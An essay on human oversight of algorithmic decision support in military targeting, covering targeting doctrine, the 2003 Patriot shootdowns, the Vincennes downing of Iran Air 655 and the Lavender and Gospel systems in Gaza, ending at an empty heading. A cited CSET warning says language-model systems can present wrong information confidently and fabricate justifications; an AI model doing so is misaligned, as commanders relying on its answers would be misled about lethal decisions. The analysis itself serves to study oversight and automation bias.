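# Human oversight and trust in AI-directed military command: what soldiers can know about decisions made by algorithms

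## Orders, algorithms and what a soldier can check

Human oversight of AI in military command means that people supervise decisions software has helped to make and have a duty to answer for the results. Armed forces use such software to find objects in imagery, combine intelligence reports, rank targets, match weapons to them and draft plans. Most of these programs are decision-support systems, which leave the formal decision to a person. Decision support is among the most widespread military uses of AI, according to *AI in Military Decision Making*, an event notice from the International Committee of the Red Cross. A hybrid decision is one that software supplied or shaped and a person approved.

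Sari (2026) notes that most definitions of an autonomous weapon centre on its capacity to select and engage targets without human intervention. With decision support, by contrast, a human still approves and usually a human still fires. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* that this formal human role has kept such systems from getting much scrutiny. It is harder to say how much the role amounts to in practice, especially for the operator, the service member who uses a system or acts on its output, as distinct from the commander who authorises its use.

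### The path of a strike order

Suppose an air force wants to bomb an enemy military compound. The American targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the work into six phases: the commander's guidance, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and damage assessment. A staff may run several phases at once.

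Once the commander has set objectives, analysts begin target development, the staff work that identifies a site or person, establishes its military character and places it on a target list. They study the enemy as a set of linked systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, and look for the parts that matter most. In NATO's version of the process, studying one such system can take many months (Ekelhof, 2018). When the compound begins to look like a target, the staff open an electronic folder for it and fill it with intelligence, planning data and legal information. These analysts work with the raw material, or something close to it, which few people later in the process do.

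Two reviews follow. In vetting, intelligence agencies recheck whether the analysts have characterised the site correctly. The Joint Chiefs make this step optional and reserve it for targets that the commander thinks are easy to misidentify or that may serve both civilians and the military, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. Ekelhof thinks it is important to vet every target and warns that skipping the step could lead to mistaken attacks and breaches of the law of war. In validation, a board asks whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and with the rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fight. Military lawyers advise on both. According to the Pentagon's 230-page manual on target development, poor diligence can have harmful strategic consequences for the United States and its allies. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence”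 in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reported this when the manual became public.

Specialists then work out how many of which weapons would do the intended damage, and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property nearby. The Joint Chiefs insist that no numeric procedure alone may decide a strike that puts civilians at risk. By the time the commander sees the target, planners have condensed the folders into short briefs, and the compound is one entry on a prioritised list. The commander approves the draft list, rejects it or approves it with changes. Legal and political advisers attend the NATO board that Ekelhof describes, where the commander may also suspend a target, for instance because the intelligence is insufficient.

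ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post that draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, contains a case study of an F-16 pilot sent to attack a compound with satellite-guided bombs on a night of cloud and heavy rain. The pilot comes at the end of the targeting process and receives a package with a description of the target, its coordinates, a collateral damage estimate, the recommended weapons, the aim point and the weather forecast. The pilot then flies to the zone from which the bomb can reach the target. A computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot will typically never see the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law.

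That pilot is comparatively well informed. When a target turns up at short notice, a crew already in the air may learn only what it needs to hit the target, not what kind of target it is or why anyone wants it struck. Artillery has its own, shorter cycle (decide, detect, deliver, assess). The Field Artillery Association's *King of Battle, Your counsel is calling* applies the legal tests to the choice of target and to surveillance of the surrounding area, so a gun crew relies on judgements that other people made before the fire order arrived.

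### Where software enters

Software was part of military decision-making well before the current AI systems. Ekelhof mentions an automated tool for predicting the effects of non-nuclear weapons and a program called DCiDE for estimating collateral damage. Newer systems are used earlier in the process and at more points. In an exercise in early 2026, the US Army's V Corps used the Maven Smart System, the American command and targeting platform built by Palantir. Software of this kind flags vehicles and equipment in surveillance video (detection) and merges satellite, signals, video and social-media data into one map (fusion). *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026) reports faster decisions, but Blanco is a soldier writing for the corps and gives no measurements. Major Jeffrey Wilson, a V Corps officer, is more informative. He warns that the outputs may be inconsistent or useless for action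 unless a unit defines inputs, parameters and data libraries to match how it actually operates.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways extend the sequence with a hypothetical case. A system combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and posts by local civilians. It then ranks possible targets and lists the sources, a confidence level and a collateral damage estimate for each. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it, and the software pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only the forces already on station, and the revised plan uses a bomb with a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer must weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

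By then, software has done the detection, fusion, ranking, weapon selection and planning. People still have real decisions to make, and the system shows its sources, but every figure the lawyer sees came from the system that proposed the target. In the older process, a weapons specialist, a collateral damage estimator and a validation board each had some chance of noticing an analyst's mistake. If one system does all their work from the same data, an out-of-date image can corrupt both the nomination and the civilian estimate, and the two will still be consistent.

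### Advice, bulk approval and direct tasking

The value of a human approval depends on the arrangement in which the person gives it. In the simplest arrangement, software advises a commander. It proposes a target or a course of action (one candidate plan for a military task), and the commander has the staff and time to ask what the proposal is based on. The invented case above starts this way.

In bulk approval, by contrast, a person approves a list or a steady stream of outputs. Commanders approved lists before AI, as the American doctrine shows, but people had developed the entries. Suppose that software produces 100 entries, 95 of them correct, and an officer has an hour to review them, or 36 seconds for each. The officer may know from past tests to expect about five errors without knowing which entries are wrong.

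In direct tasking, the machine sends tasks straight to the operator. For example, a program might match a suspected rocket launcher to the nearest gun battery and send the crew its coordinates, under rules that a commander set that morning. The commander does not know about this particular launcher. The system is not an autonomous weapon, because the crew must fire, but the crew are the only people who judge this target, and they may have only the coordinates to base that judgement on.

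The same software can serve all of these arrangements, and a unit can shift between them without anyone changing a setting. A commander who questions every recommendation in a quiet week but approves forty with little scrutiny in an afternoon of heavy fighting has gone from taking advice to approving in bulk.

### Why soldiers relied on orders they could not verify

The person who fires a weapon may be unable to verify the order even when AI is not involved. In the ICRC case, the F-16 pilot could not verify the order and relied on superiors who had briefed the mission and validated the target, on the aircraft's computer and on the bomb's guidance system.

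Soldiers had decent reasons for relying on superiors. An order came from an officer who had the authority to issue it and who could lose a command, or face a court, for issuing a bad one. Shared training helped, because a pilot who has learned the same doctrine as the planners knows roughly what a collateral damage estimate involves. In a small unit, people also knew their commander, had seen that person under pressure, and had a view on whether he or she took care. All of this was evidence about people and procedures, not about whether a particular compound was the right target. Secrecy kept soldiers from checking the intelligence themselves, because an intercepted call soon stops being useful if every crew knows about it. Even a manual of method, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

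People disagree about whether a pilot in this position exercises control. The campaign group Article 36 holds that pressing a fire button on a computer's cue, without awareness of what is going on, is not human control in any substantive sense. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* sets out and criticises a common formula that requires information about the attack, a positive human action and accountability for the outcome. The F-16 pilot takes the action but has the information only at second hand. According to the ICRC post, control in a modern air force is distributed among analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders, so the question is whether the organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. That seems right for the F-16, provided that somebody further up actually assessed the attack.

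### What an algorithm changes

Software that finds and ranks targets makes that proviso harder to satisfy. A pilot's superior who wanted to know why the compound was on the list could once ask an analyst. American doctrine also calls for passing such reasoning down the chain of command. The Joint Chiefs write that unit planners do significantly better work when they understand the reasoning behind their tasking. A machine-learning model may provide only a score and a list of its input data. The commander then knows no more about the reason than the pilot does, because the score comes from a mass of numerical weights that nobody can read as an argument.

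A commander cannot question software the way they would question an officer. An analyst who is pressed may admit that the picture is four days old. A system built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, will also answer questions, but CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns that such models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications. Such an answer could make the commander more confident without making them better informed. An officer who pads a target folder also risks their career, which is part of why others can rely on the folder. Software can't be punished, so any deterrent has to work on the people who build, buy or use it.

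The pilot already trusted the bomb's computer, which nobody can cross-examine or court-martial. But the release point follows from things like speed, height and wind, and engineers can test the calculation on a range. CSET separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which we lack accurate models and directly observed data. Whether the men in a compound are fighters is a question about people, so it is closer to the second kind.

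### Three kinds of checking

To check an output, a soldier compares it with what is actually there. A drone crew, for example, can point a camera at a reported missile launcher and see whether it is a launcher or a milk lorry. This takes a sensor, a clear view and a few minutes, but the F-16 pilot had no view of the target.

Checking the sources means examining the material an output is based on, including which images were used, when they were taken, and who translated the intercept. An analyst with access to that material can do this, but an operator usually cannot. The check catches stale or planted data but may miss a bad inference from good data.

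The remaining possibility is for a soldier to accept an output because a testing office has measured how often the system is right. This takes no time at the moment of use and works in darkness, and the pilot trusted the guidance system on this basis. But a success rate cannot show whether the system is right about the compound below, and it holds only where conditions resemble those of the test. CSET notes that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. It recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification of units, and an officer in each unit who records the system's flaws and its users' mistakes. These measures would give soldiers better grounds for trusting the system, but they would still be relying on other people's checks.

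Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, describes outputs for which these checks mostly don't work. A classification is verifiable in principle because the vehicle either is a tank or isn't, and if the software was wrong, engineers can retrain it. But a plan, or a forecast of what the enemy intends, can't be compared with anything in advance. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was sound, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff would judge the whole team of people and machines by how well it adapts over repeated decisions. That might help a staff in a long campaign, but it offers little to a crew with ten minutes to assess a single order.

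### Too much trust, too little, and calibrated trust

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an analyst who would have called a blurred shape a water truck sees that the software has labelled it "rocket launcher" and passes that label on without checking it. Pfaff, following work by John Zerilli and colleagues, argues that the danger can grow as systems improve, because users who stay alert when a program fails every day stop checking once it fails only twice a year.

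Algorithm aversion is the reverse error of rejecting a machine's output when it is more reliable than the alternative. For example, a gunnery officer who sees fire-control software miss badly once might go back to calculating by hand, even though that leads to more misses. In war this error can also kill civilians, so simply telling soldiers to distrust the machine is not safe.

Calibrated trust is reliance that rises and falls with how reliable the system is at the task at hand. For example, a crew accepts a vehicle detector's labels in open desert, where it tested well, but confirms each one by eye in a town, where nobody has tested it. To do this, the crew must know the test results, recognise that conditions have changed and have time to look. Calibration therefore depends partly on what the organisation tells its soldiers, because even a conscientious operator who lacks the test results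 can only guess how reliable the system is.

### Four questions for a hybrid decision

To establish what human oversight amounted to in a given case, it helps to ask what the person at the end of the chain knew, what that person could have checked in the time available, what he or she could have refused, and what investigators could reconstruct afterwards. Oversight can be adequate in one of these respects and not in another. For example, a soldier may have a legal right to refuse an order but no way to tell when that right applies.

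The F-16 pilot knew what was in the package. The pilot had time to confirm that the loaded coordinates matched the briefed ones, but not to confirm what stood there. The pilot would have needed grounds to refuse, and the package offered none unless something in it was obviously wrong. Reconstructing the decision afterwards looks more feasible, because the target folder, the board's approval and the tasking order together make up an audit trail, a record of the data, outputs and human actions behind a decision. Even this record has gaps. Ekelhof notes that collateral damage from air strikes may not be apparent without an assessment on the ground. If the folder held a model's score in place of an analyst's reasoning, investigators could still find out who approved the compound as a target and when, but they might never learn why it had looked like a military target.

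## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three crew members. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system in which a radar tracks objects, software classifies them, and launchers fire missiles at the threats. The 2003 software applied criteria programmed by people and had little in common with today's machine learning. But Patriot crews were in much the same position as the operators of newer systems, because they saw a label on a screen and had to decide quickly whether to believe it.

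### The Tornado engagement

The main public account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries.

At 2.48 am local time, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, notes that Patriot had no assigned air defence role in this war. But batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters.

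The Tornado's pilot began to descend towards the base. Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were broad enough to include a Tornado descending to land. The battery's screen showed its crew the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

The crew then queried the track using identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. They got no reply and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft while following its self-defence rules of engagement.

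### What the crew could have checked

An IFF query was the obvious check for the crew to make, but getting no reply was weaker confirmation than it seemed. The software had already counted the same lack of a reply as one reason to classify the track as a missile.

The crew could also have kept watching. The Ministry of Defence reports that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But waiting would have risked the crew's own lives if the symbol was right, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had completed the training the Army required, but it focused on generic threats and taught them too little about threats specific to Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm.

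The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. They also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, though their equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form, was working.

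The Patriot crew could not have known that the Tornado was not replying because of a fault. Ground staff had tested its Mode 4 successfully before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. If the failure disabled every mode, the missing Mode 1 codes would have made no difference to this aircraft, although the board concluded that their absence made the accident more likely. The airmen were in a similar position. They had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew that theirs had failed.

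The rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence but, as far as the ministry's account shows, did not require it to. The crew could have held their fire, but they had no information that would have made this seem sensible.

### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of the F/A-18, was killed while flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Commanders had added a precaution by then. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who led the Army's internal work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how it failed.

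Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, and its seeker found White's aircraft instead.

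A human formally controlled the launch, but the tactical director gave the order that released the missile without deciding to fire, because he either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for him because it concluded that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thinks that this was hindsight bias and that the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. The reprimand would also have blamed someone close to the launch for a hazard that other people had built into the procedure.

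### What the inquiries found and what changed

The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in the war as a whole. Its full report is classified, but in the public summary the board judges the system a substantial success against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them caused damage or casualties. The board warns that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

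The board identified several weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Air defence systems shared much less information than planners often assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was also largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but this war involved nine missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition flights.

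Because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles, a highly accurate system could still be dangerous. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 flights, alongside the nine real ones. Almost a third of the alarms would then be false, although the software had classified 99.99% of friendly flights correctly. A crew that trusts the system for its general accuracy needs to know this but can't learn it from the screen. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft in the 11 actual engagements.

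Hawley traces the problem to the origins of the automatic mode. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to misidentify. Patriot worked in lower, more crowded skies. The Army first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished paper in 1992. He recalls that a senior member of the Army's investigating team later told him he had predicted in that paper everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

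The British board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination over airspace. The commander who reviewed its work added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should cover every type of IFF failure. In May 2004, the Ministry of Defence said the recommendations were being implemented. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, better sharing of information, safe return corridors for aircraft, and more operator control over Patriot, with new software, displays and training to support it.

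After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. A battery then needed specific permission for each engagement, which Hawley considers impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often too little time to ask. Patriot did not fire again in that war, but it also faced no more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out how the restriction would have affected its defence against them.

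The Army later added oversight of firing decisions, included similar incidents in training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may be the acceptance that the system can be wrong. Yet he wrote in 2017 that training was not substantially longer, that soldiers still left the job before they became truly proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the crew's formal role.

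### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

An earlier disaster involving a US Navy cruiser is evidence against the idea that crews should trust their own judgement more and the machine less. On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship destroyed the airliner, which had some 290 people on board.

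The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles to them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the Department of Defense published as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team could compare the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes, which recorded the airliner's movements second by second.

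Throughout its flight, the airliner transmitted the Mode III IFF code its control tower had assigned. But about three minutes after take-off, an operator on the Vincennes reported a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had pointed his IFF device at the airfield, its range setting did not follow the airliner automatically, and atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far. Another operator then labelled the track "F-14" on the ship's large display.

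The crew had some chances to correct the mistake. One officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him. A sailor missed the flight in the published schedule, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the times were in different time zones, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, but the airliner never answered. Rogers held fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away because the ship had detected no electronic emissions that would confirm it was a fighter.

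Then operators began to report that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Comparing the tapes with the account the Vincennes sent its superiors later that day shows that the tapes contradict these reports.

| | Ship's data tapes, at launch | Ship's report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |

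The captain's main adviser on air threats passed on reports that the aircraft was descending without checking them. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, pointed out that a quick look at the officer's console would have shown the aircraft climbing. The officer explained that he had trusted colleagues he knew to be reliable. Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which a person already convinced of a threat rejects data that do not fit.

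Rogers was in a worse position to check. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took up most of his attention. The large display he relied on could not show altitude in real time. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of both the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot losses, attributes such accidents to flawed acquisition and software development, and the display is a good example. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended redesigning the displays so that vital data would stand out.

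Crist thought that the last false altitude report might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted it, given the unanswered warnings and the lack of time. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from the ship's system, and found no negligence by Navy personnel. Crist issued the adviser a letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn after Crowe objected.

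### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

The crew's error was less simple than some accounts suggest. The Department of Defense investigation supports the statement in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), that Aegis identified the aircraft as climbing after take-off, but not that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, which remained a matter for human judgement. The ship's radar operators could not even tell how large a contact was.

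The Mode III code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one. Investigators found that Iranian military aircraft had used all the IFF modes and had at times followed commercial air routes. The system had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, and the crew themselves had labeled the track "F-14". After one of them placed too much weight on a single IFF reading, they acted against the system's measurements of altitude and speed, apparently without noticing the conflict.

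We know this only because of the tapes. The Pentagon first said publicly that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings reversed both points. The tapes recorded what many operators did at their consoles, but investigators could not recover the console actions of the captain or his senior officers.

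### How the Army and Navy used similar systems

Kahn and colleagues use the two cases to compare how the services governed similar technology. Patriot and Aegis can both identify tracks and fire automatically, while a human can stop them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and critics faulted Army training for rote drills that left little room for judgement. The Navy gave more of the work to people. Several sailors help identify a track on an Aegis ship, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training can build in a bias towards the machine or the human, and that neither approach rules out disaster.

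That conclusion seems right, but the contrast is less sharp than they suggest. Part of their evidence for the Navy's scepticism is a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident. There the Navy warned crews that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning, but also told them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they got no correct reply, which is close to the reasoning that led to the loss of the Tornado.

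The two cases show that a human with firing authority can fail by deferring to a machine or by overriding what it has recorded. They don't establish how often each error happens, which requires experiments such as those researchers have run with cadets. Telling the Patriot crew to trust their system more would not have helped, and telling the Vincennes crew to trust theirs less might have made things worse. The Patriot crew needed a source of information that did not depend on the Tornado's broken transponder, and training that made it acceptable to wait. On the Vincennes, someone needed to read the altitude already on the console before repeating the report to the captain.

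## Lavender and target approval in Gaza

The crews of the Patriot battery and the Vincennes each judged one radar track while they thought an attack was coming. By contrast, Israeli intelligence officers in the Gaza war that began in October 2023 approved many people as targets, one after another, from lists that software had helped to compile. One officer has said he typically spent about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli military says its analysts examine every target independently.

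### What Gospel and Lavender do

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other fixed sites, while Lavender helps identify people, according to IEMed (2025), the yearbook of the European Institute of the Mediterranean. Analysts use Gospel to search a huge store of intercepted messages, satellite images and social media data, and it returns the coordinates of suspected tunnels, rockets and other targets, according to *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation that drew on documents and more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. The investigation also describes an image-recognition program that looked for a type of fabric Hamas used to hide its digging. A former officer said such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

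Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system produced 100 a day. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, and the IDF said that AI had helped to select many of them, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). These figures don't show how many of the proposed targets were sound. Human Rights Watch (2024), citing media reports, says that Gospel's targets include the family homes of suspected militants and civilian structures that the military attacks to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas.

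Lavender gives residents of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses a method called positive unlabelled learning. In this method, engineers give the program data on people the military already suspects, and it searches everyone else's data for similar patterns. The Post's sources said a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or if they often changed their address or phone number. In a war that has displaced most of the population, many civilians often change both.

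In practice, the targeting of buildings and people overlaps. The Post reports that estimates from the algorithms fed into Gospel, and that marking a person soon led to marking a building. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when someone on the list entered a certain place, often the family home, where aircraft could then bomb them.

### What the officers told +972

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that in earlier wars the army used the term "human target" only for senior commanders, and an officer had to establish the person's rank, home and whereabouts before a strike. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel, the army decided to target every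 member of Hamas's military wing regardless of rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it used the Lavender system to identify them. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender's lists. They judged that 90% of these people belonged to Hamas, and the army then approved the lists for general use. From then on, according to the officers, the army asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order, without requiring them to find out why it had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence.

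For suspected junior militants, the officers said, the only remaining check on identity was to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's name probably meant a mistake. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target at this stage and got through dozens a day. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* quotes one of the officers as telling the Guardian that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". After this check, a strike still required an estimate of the expected civilian deaths.

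By B.'s own figures, checking 60 names at 20 seconds each took only 20 minutes. He may have had plenty of other work, but the check was probably short because the army had decided that a short check was enough. Another officer explained that verifying a senior commander was worth an analyst's time, but that for a junior militant the army would accept the margin of error and the civilian deaths that came with it.

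B. also favoured the system because he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in the room, including him, had lost people on 7 October. His argument is serious, since grief and anger can distort judgement and rejecting a more accurate algorithm can also harm people. But nobody has published an error rate for analysts working without Lavender in the same weeks, so we can't tell whether the software did better. Even if it chose names without emotion, as B. valued, people still decided how many names to ask for, and he described constant pressure from above to bring more.

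### The military's description

The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition. It also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

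The IDF (2024) gives a fuller account of target approval on a web page first published in June 2024. It says a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after considering legal and humanitarian advice. Gospel suggests objects that may deserve an analyst's attention, and the analyst examines the basis for the suggestion. Appearing in Lavender is not enough to make someone a target. The rules require a separate assessment of civilian harm for each strike and don't permit approval by category. In the IDF's view, the tools make analysis more precise by helping analysts find relevant, up-to-date sources.

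Most of this describes rules. The statement that analysts must examine each target could be true even if, for some weeks, many of them did not. The statement that the IDF has no system for predicting who is a terrorist is a stronger claim, and evidence from inside the military counts against it. In a February 2023 presentation cited by Human Rights Watch, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that rates how likely people are to be associated with a militant group. Three people familiar with the systems also told the Post that Lavender produces such scores. Human Rights Watch could not confirm that the tool in the presentation was Lavender, but it would be odd for the unit to build such a tool and not use it in a war against Hamas.

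### Three minutes to five hours

The Post's investigation gives the best evidence against a uniform 20-second check. About 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock early in the war, and many analysts had to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender. Vetting could take from three minutes to five hours.

In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of cadets at the US Military Academy, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the Post and conclude that the early reports of approval within seconds were probably incorrect. They think Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. If they are right, the important decisions came well before anyone looked at a name, and slower approval alone would not have changed much.

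The Post's reporting supports only part of this reading. It says that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. As Kahn and colleagues argue, that was a decision about how much confidence to require. But one of the Post's sources also said that at certain times the military required only confirmation that the target was male, the check B. described. Another said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. One source said the military first cut the work in half, which he thought acceptable in war, and "then they sometimes cut all the work". The Post does not report what score a person needed to become a target.

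The two investigations conflict less than the footnote suggests. The officers Abraham interviewed were describing junior suspects in the first weeks of the war, and they said senior commanders still got closer attention. The Post's range covers buildings identified by Gospel as well as people identified by Lavender, and the Post does not report how many cases fell at either end. A unit could spend five hours on a brigade commander and 20 seconds on a man it took for a foot soldier. The proportion of approvals that were as quick as B.'s remains unknown.

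### A list of 37,000 names that is 90% accurate

If 90% of the 37,000 names were right, the approvers would have had to find 3,700 errors. That figure is not an estimate of how many people the army killed by mistake, because the army did not strike everyone on the list and the list kept changing.

Checking that a target was male would have caught a wrong entry only if the person was a woman. If one in ten of the wrong entries was a woman, the check would have removed 370 names and left 3,330 wrongly marked men, raising the list's accuracy from 90% to about 91%. Even if half were women, 1,850 wrongly marked men would have remained. The true share was probably well below half, because B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant passed his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Abraham's sources described several kinds of error, which the table lists alongside the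 type of evidence that might have exposed them.

| Why the name is wrong | Does a check for men catch it? | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A militant gave his phone to his wife | Yes | |
| A militant gave his phone to his son or brother | No | Recent evidence of who uses the phone |
| A man shares a militant's name and nickname | No | An address, photograph or relative's name |
| A civil defence worker communicates much as militants do | No | Evidence of his job |

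An analyst would need a few minutes, and access to the sources, to do anything in the right-hand column. Spending three minutes on each of the 37,000 names would take 1,850 hours, or about six hours for each of the 300 people at the targeting centre. Spending five hours on each name would take 185,000 hours, or about 77 eight-hour days per person. The army could hardly have given every junior suspect the fullest vetting that the Post describes, but it seems to have had time for a brief look at the sources for each one.

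Facial recognition offered another check. One soldier told the Post that the military obtained photographs of people in their homes and compared them with pictures in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate to him. But a match only confirms who is in the house, and doesn't show whether Lavender was right to mark that person. Some soldiers also worried that nobody was checking whether the people were still active members.

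### What the 90% leaves out

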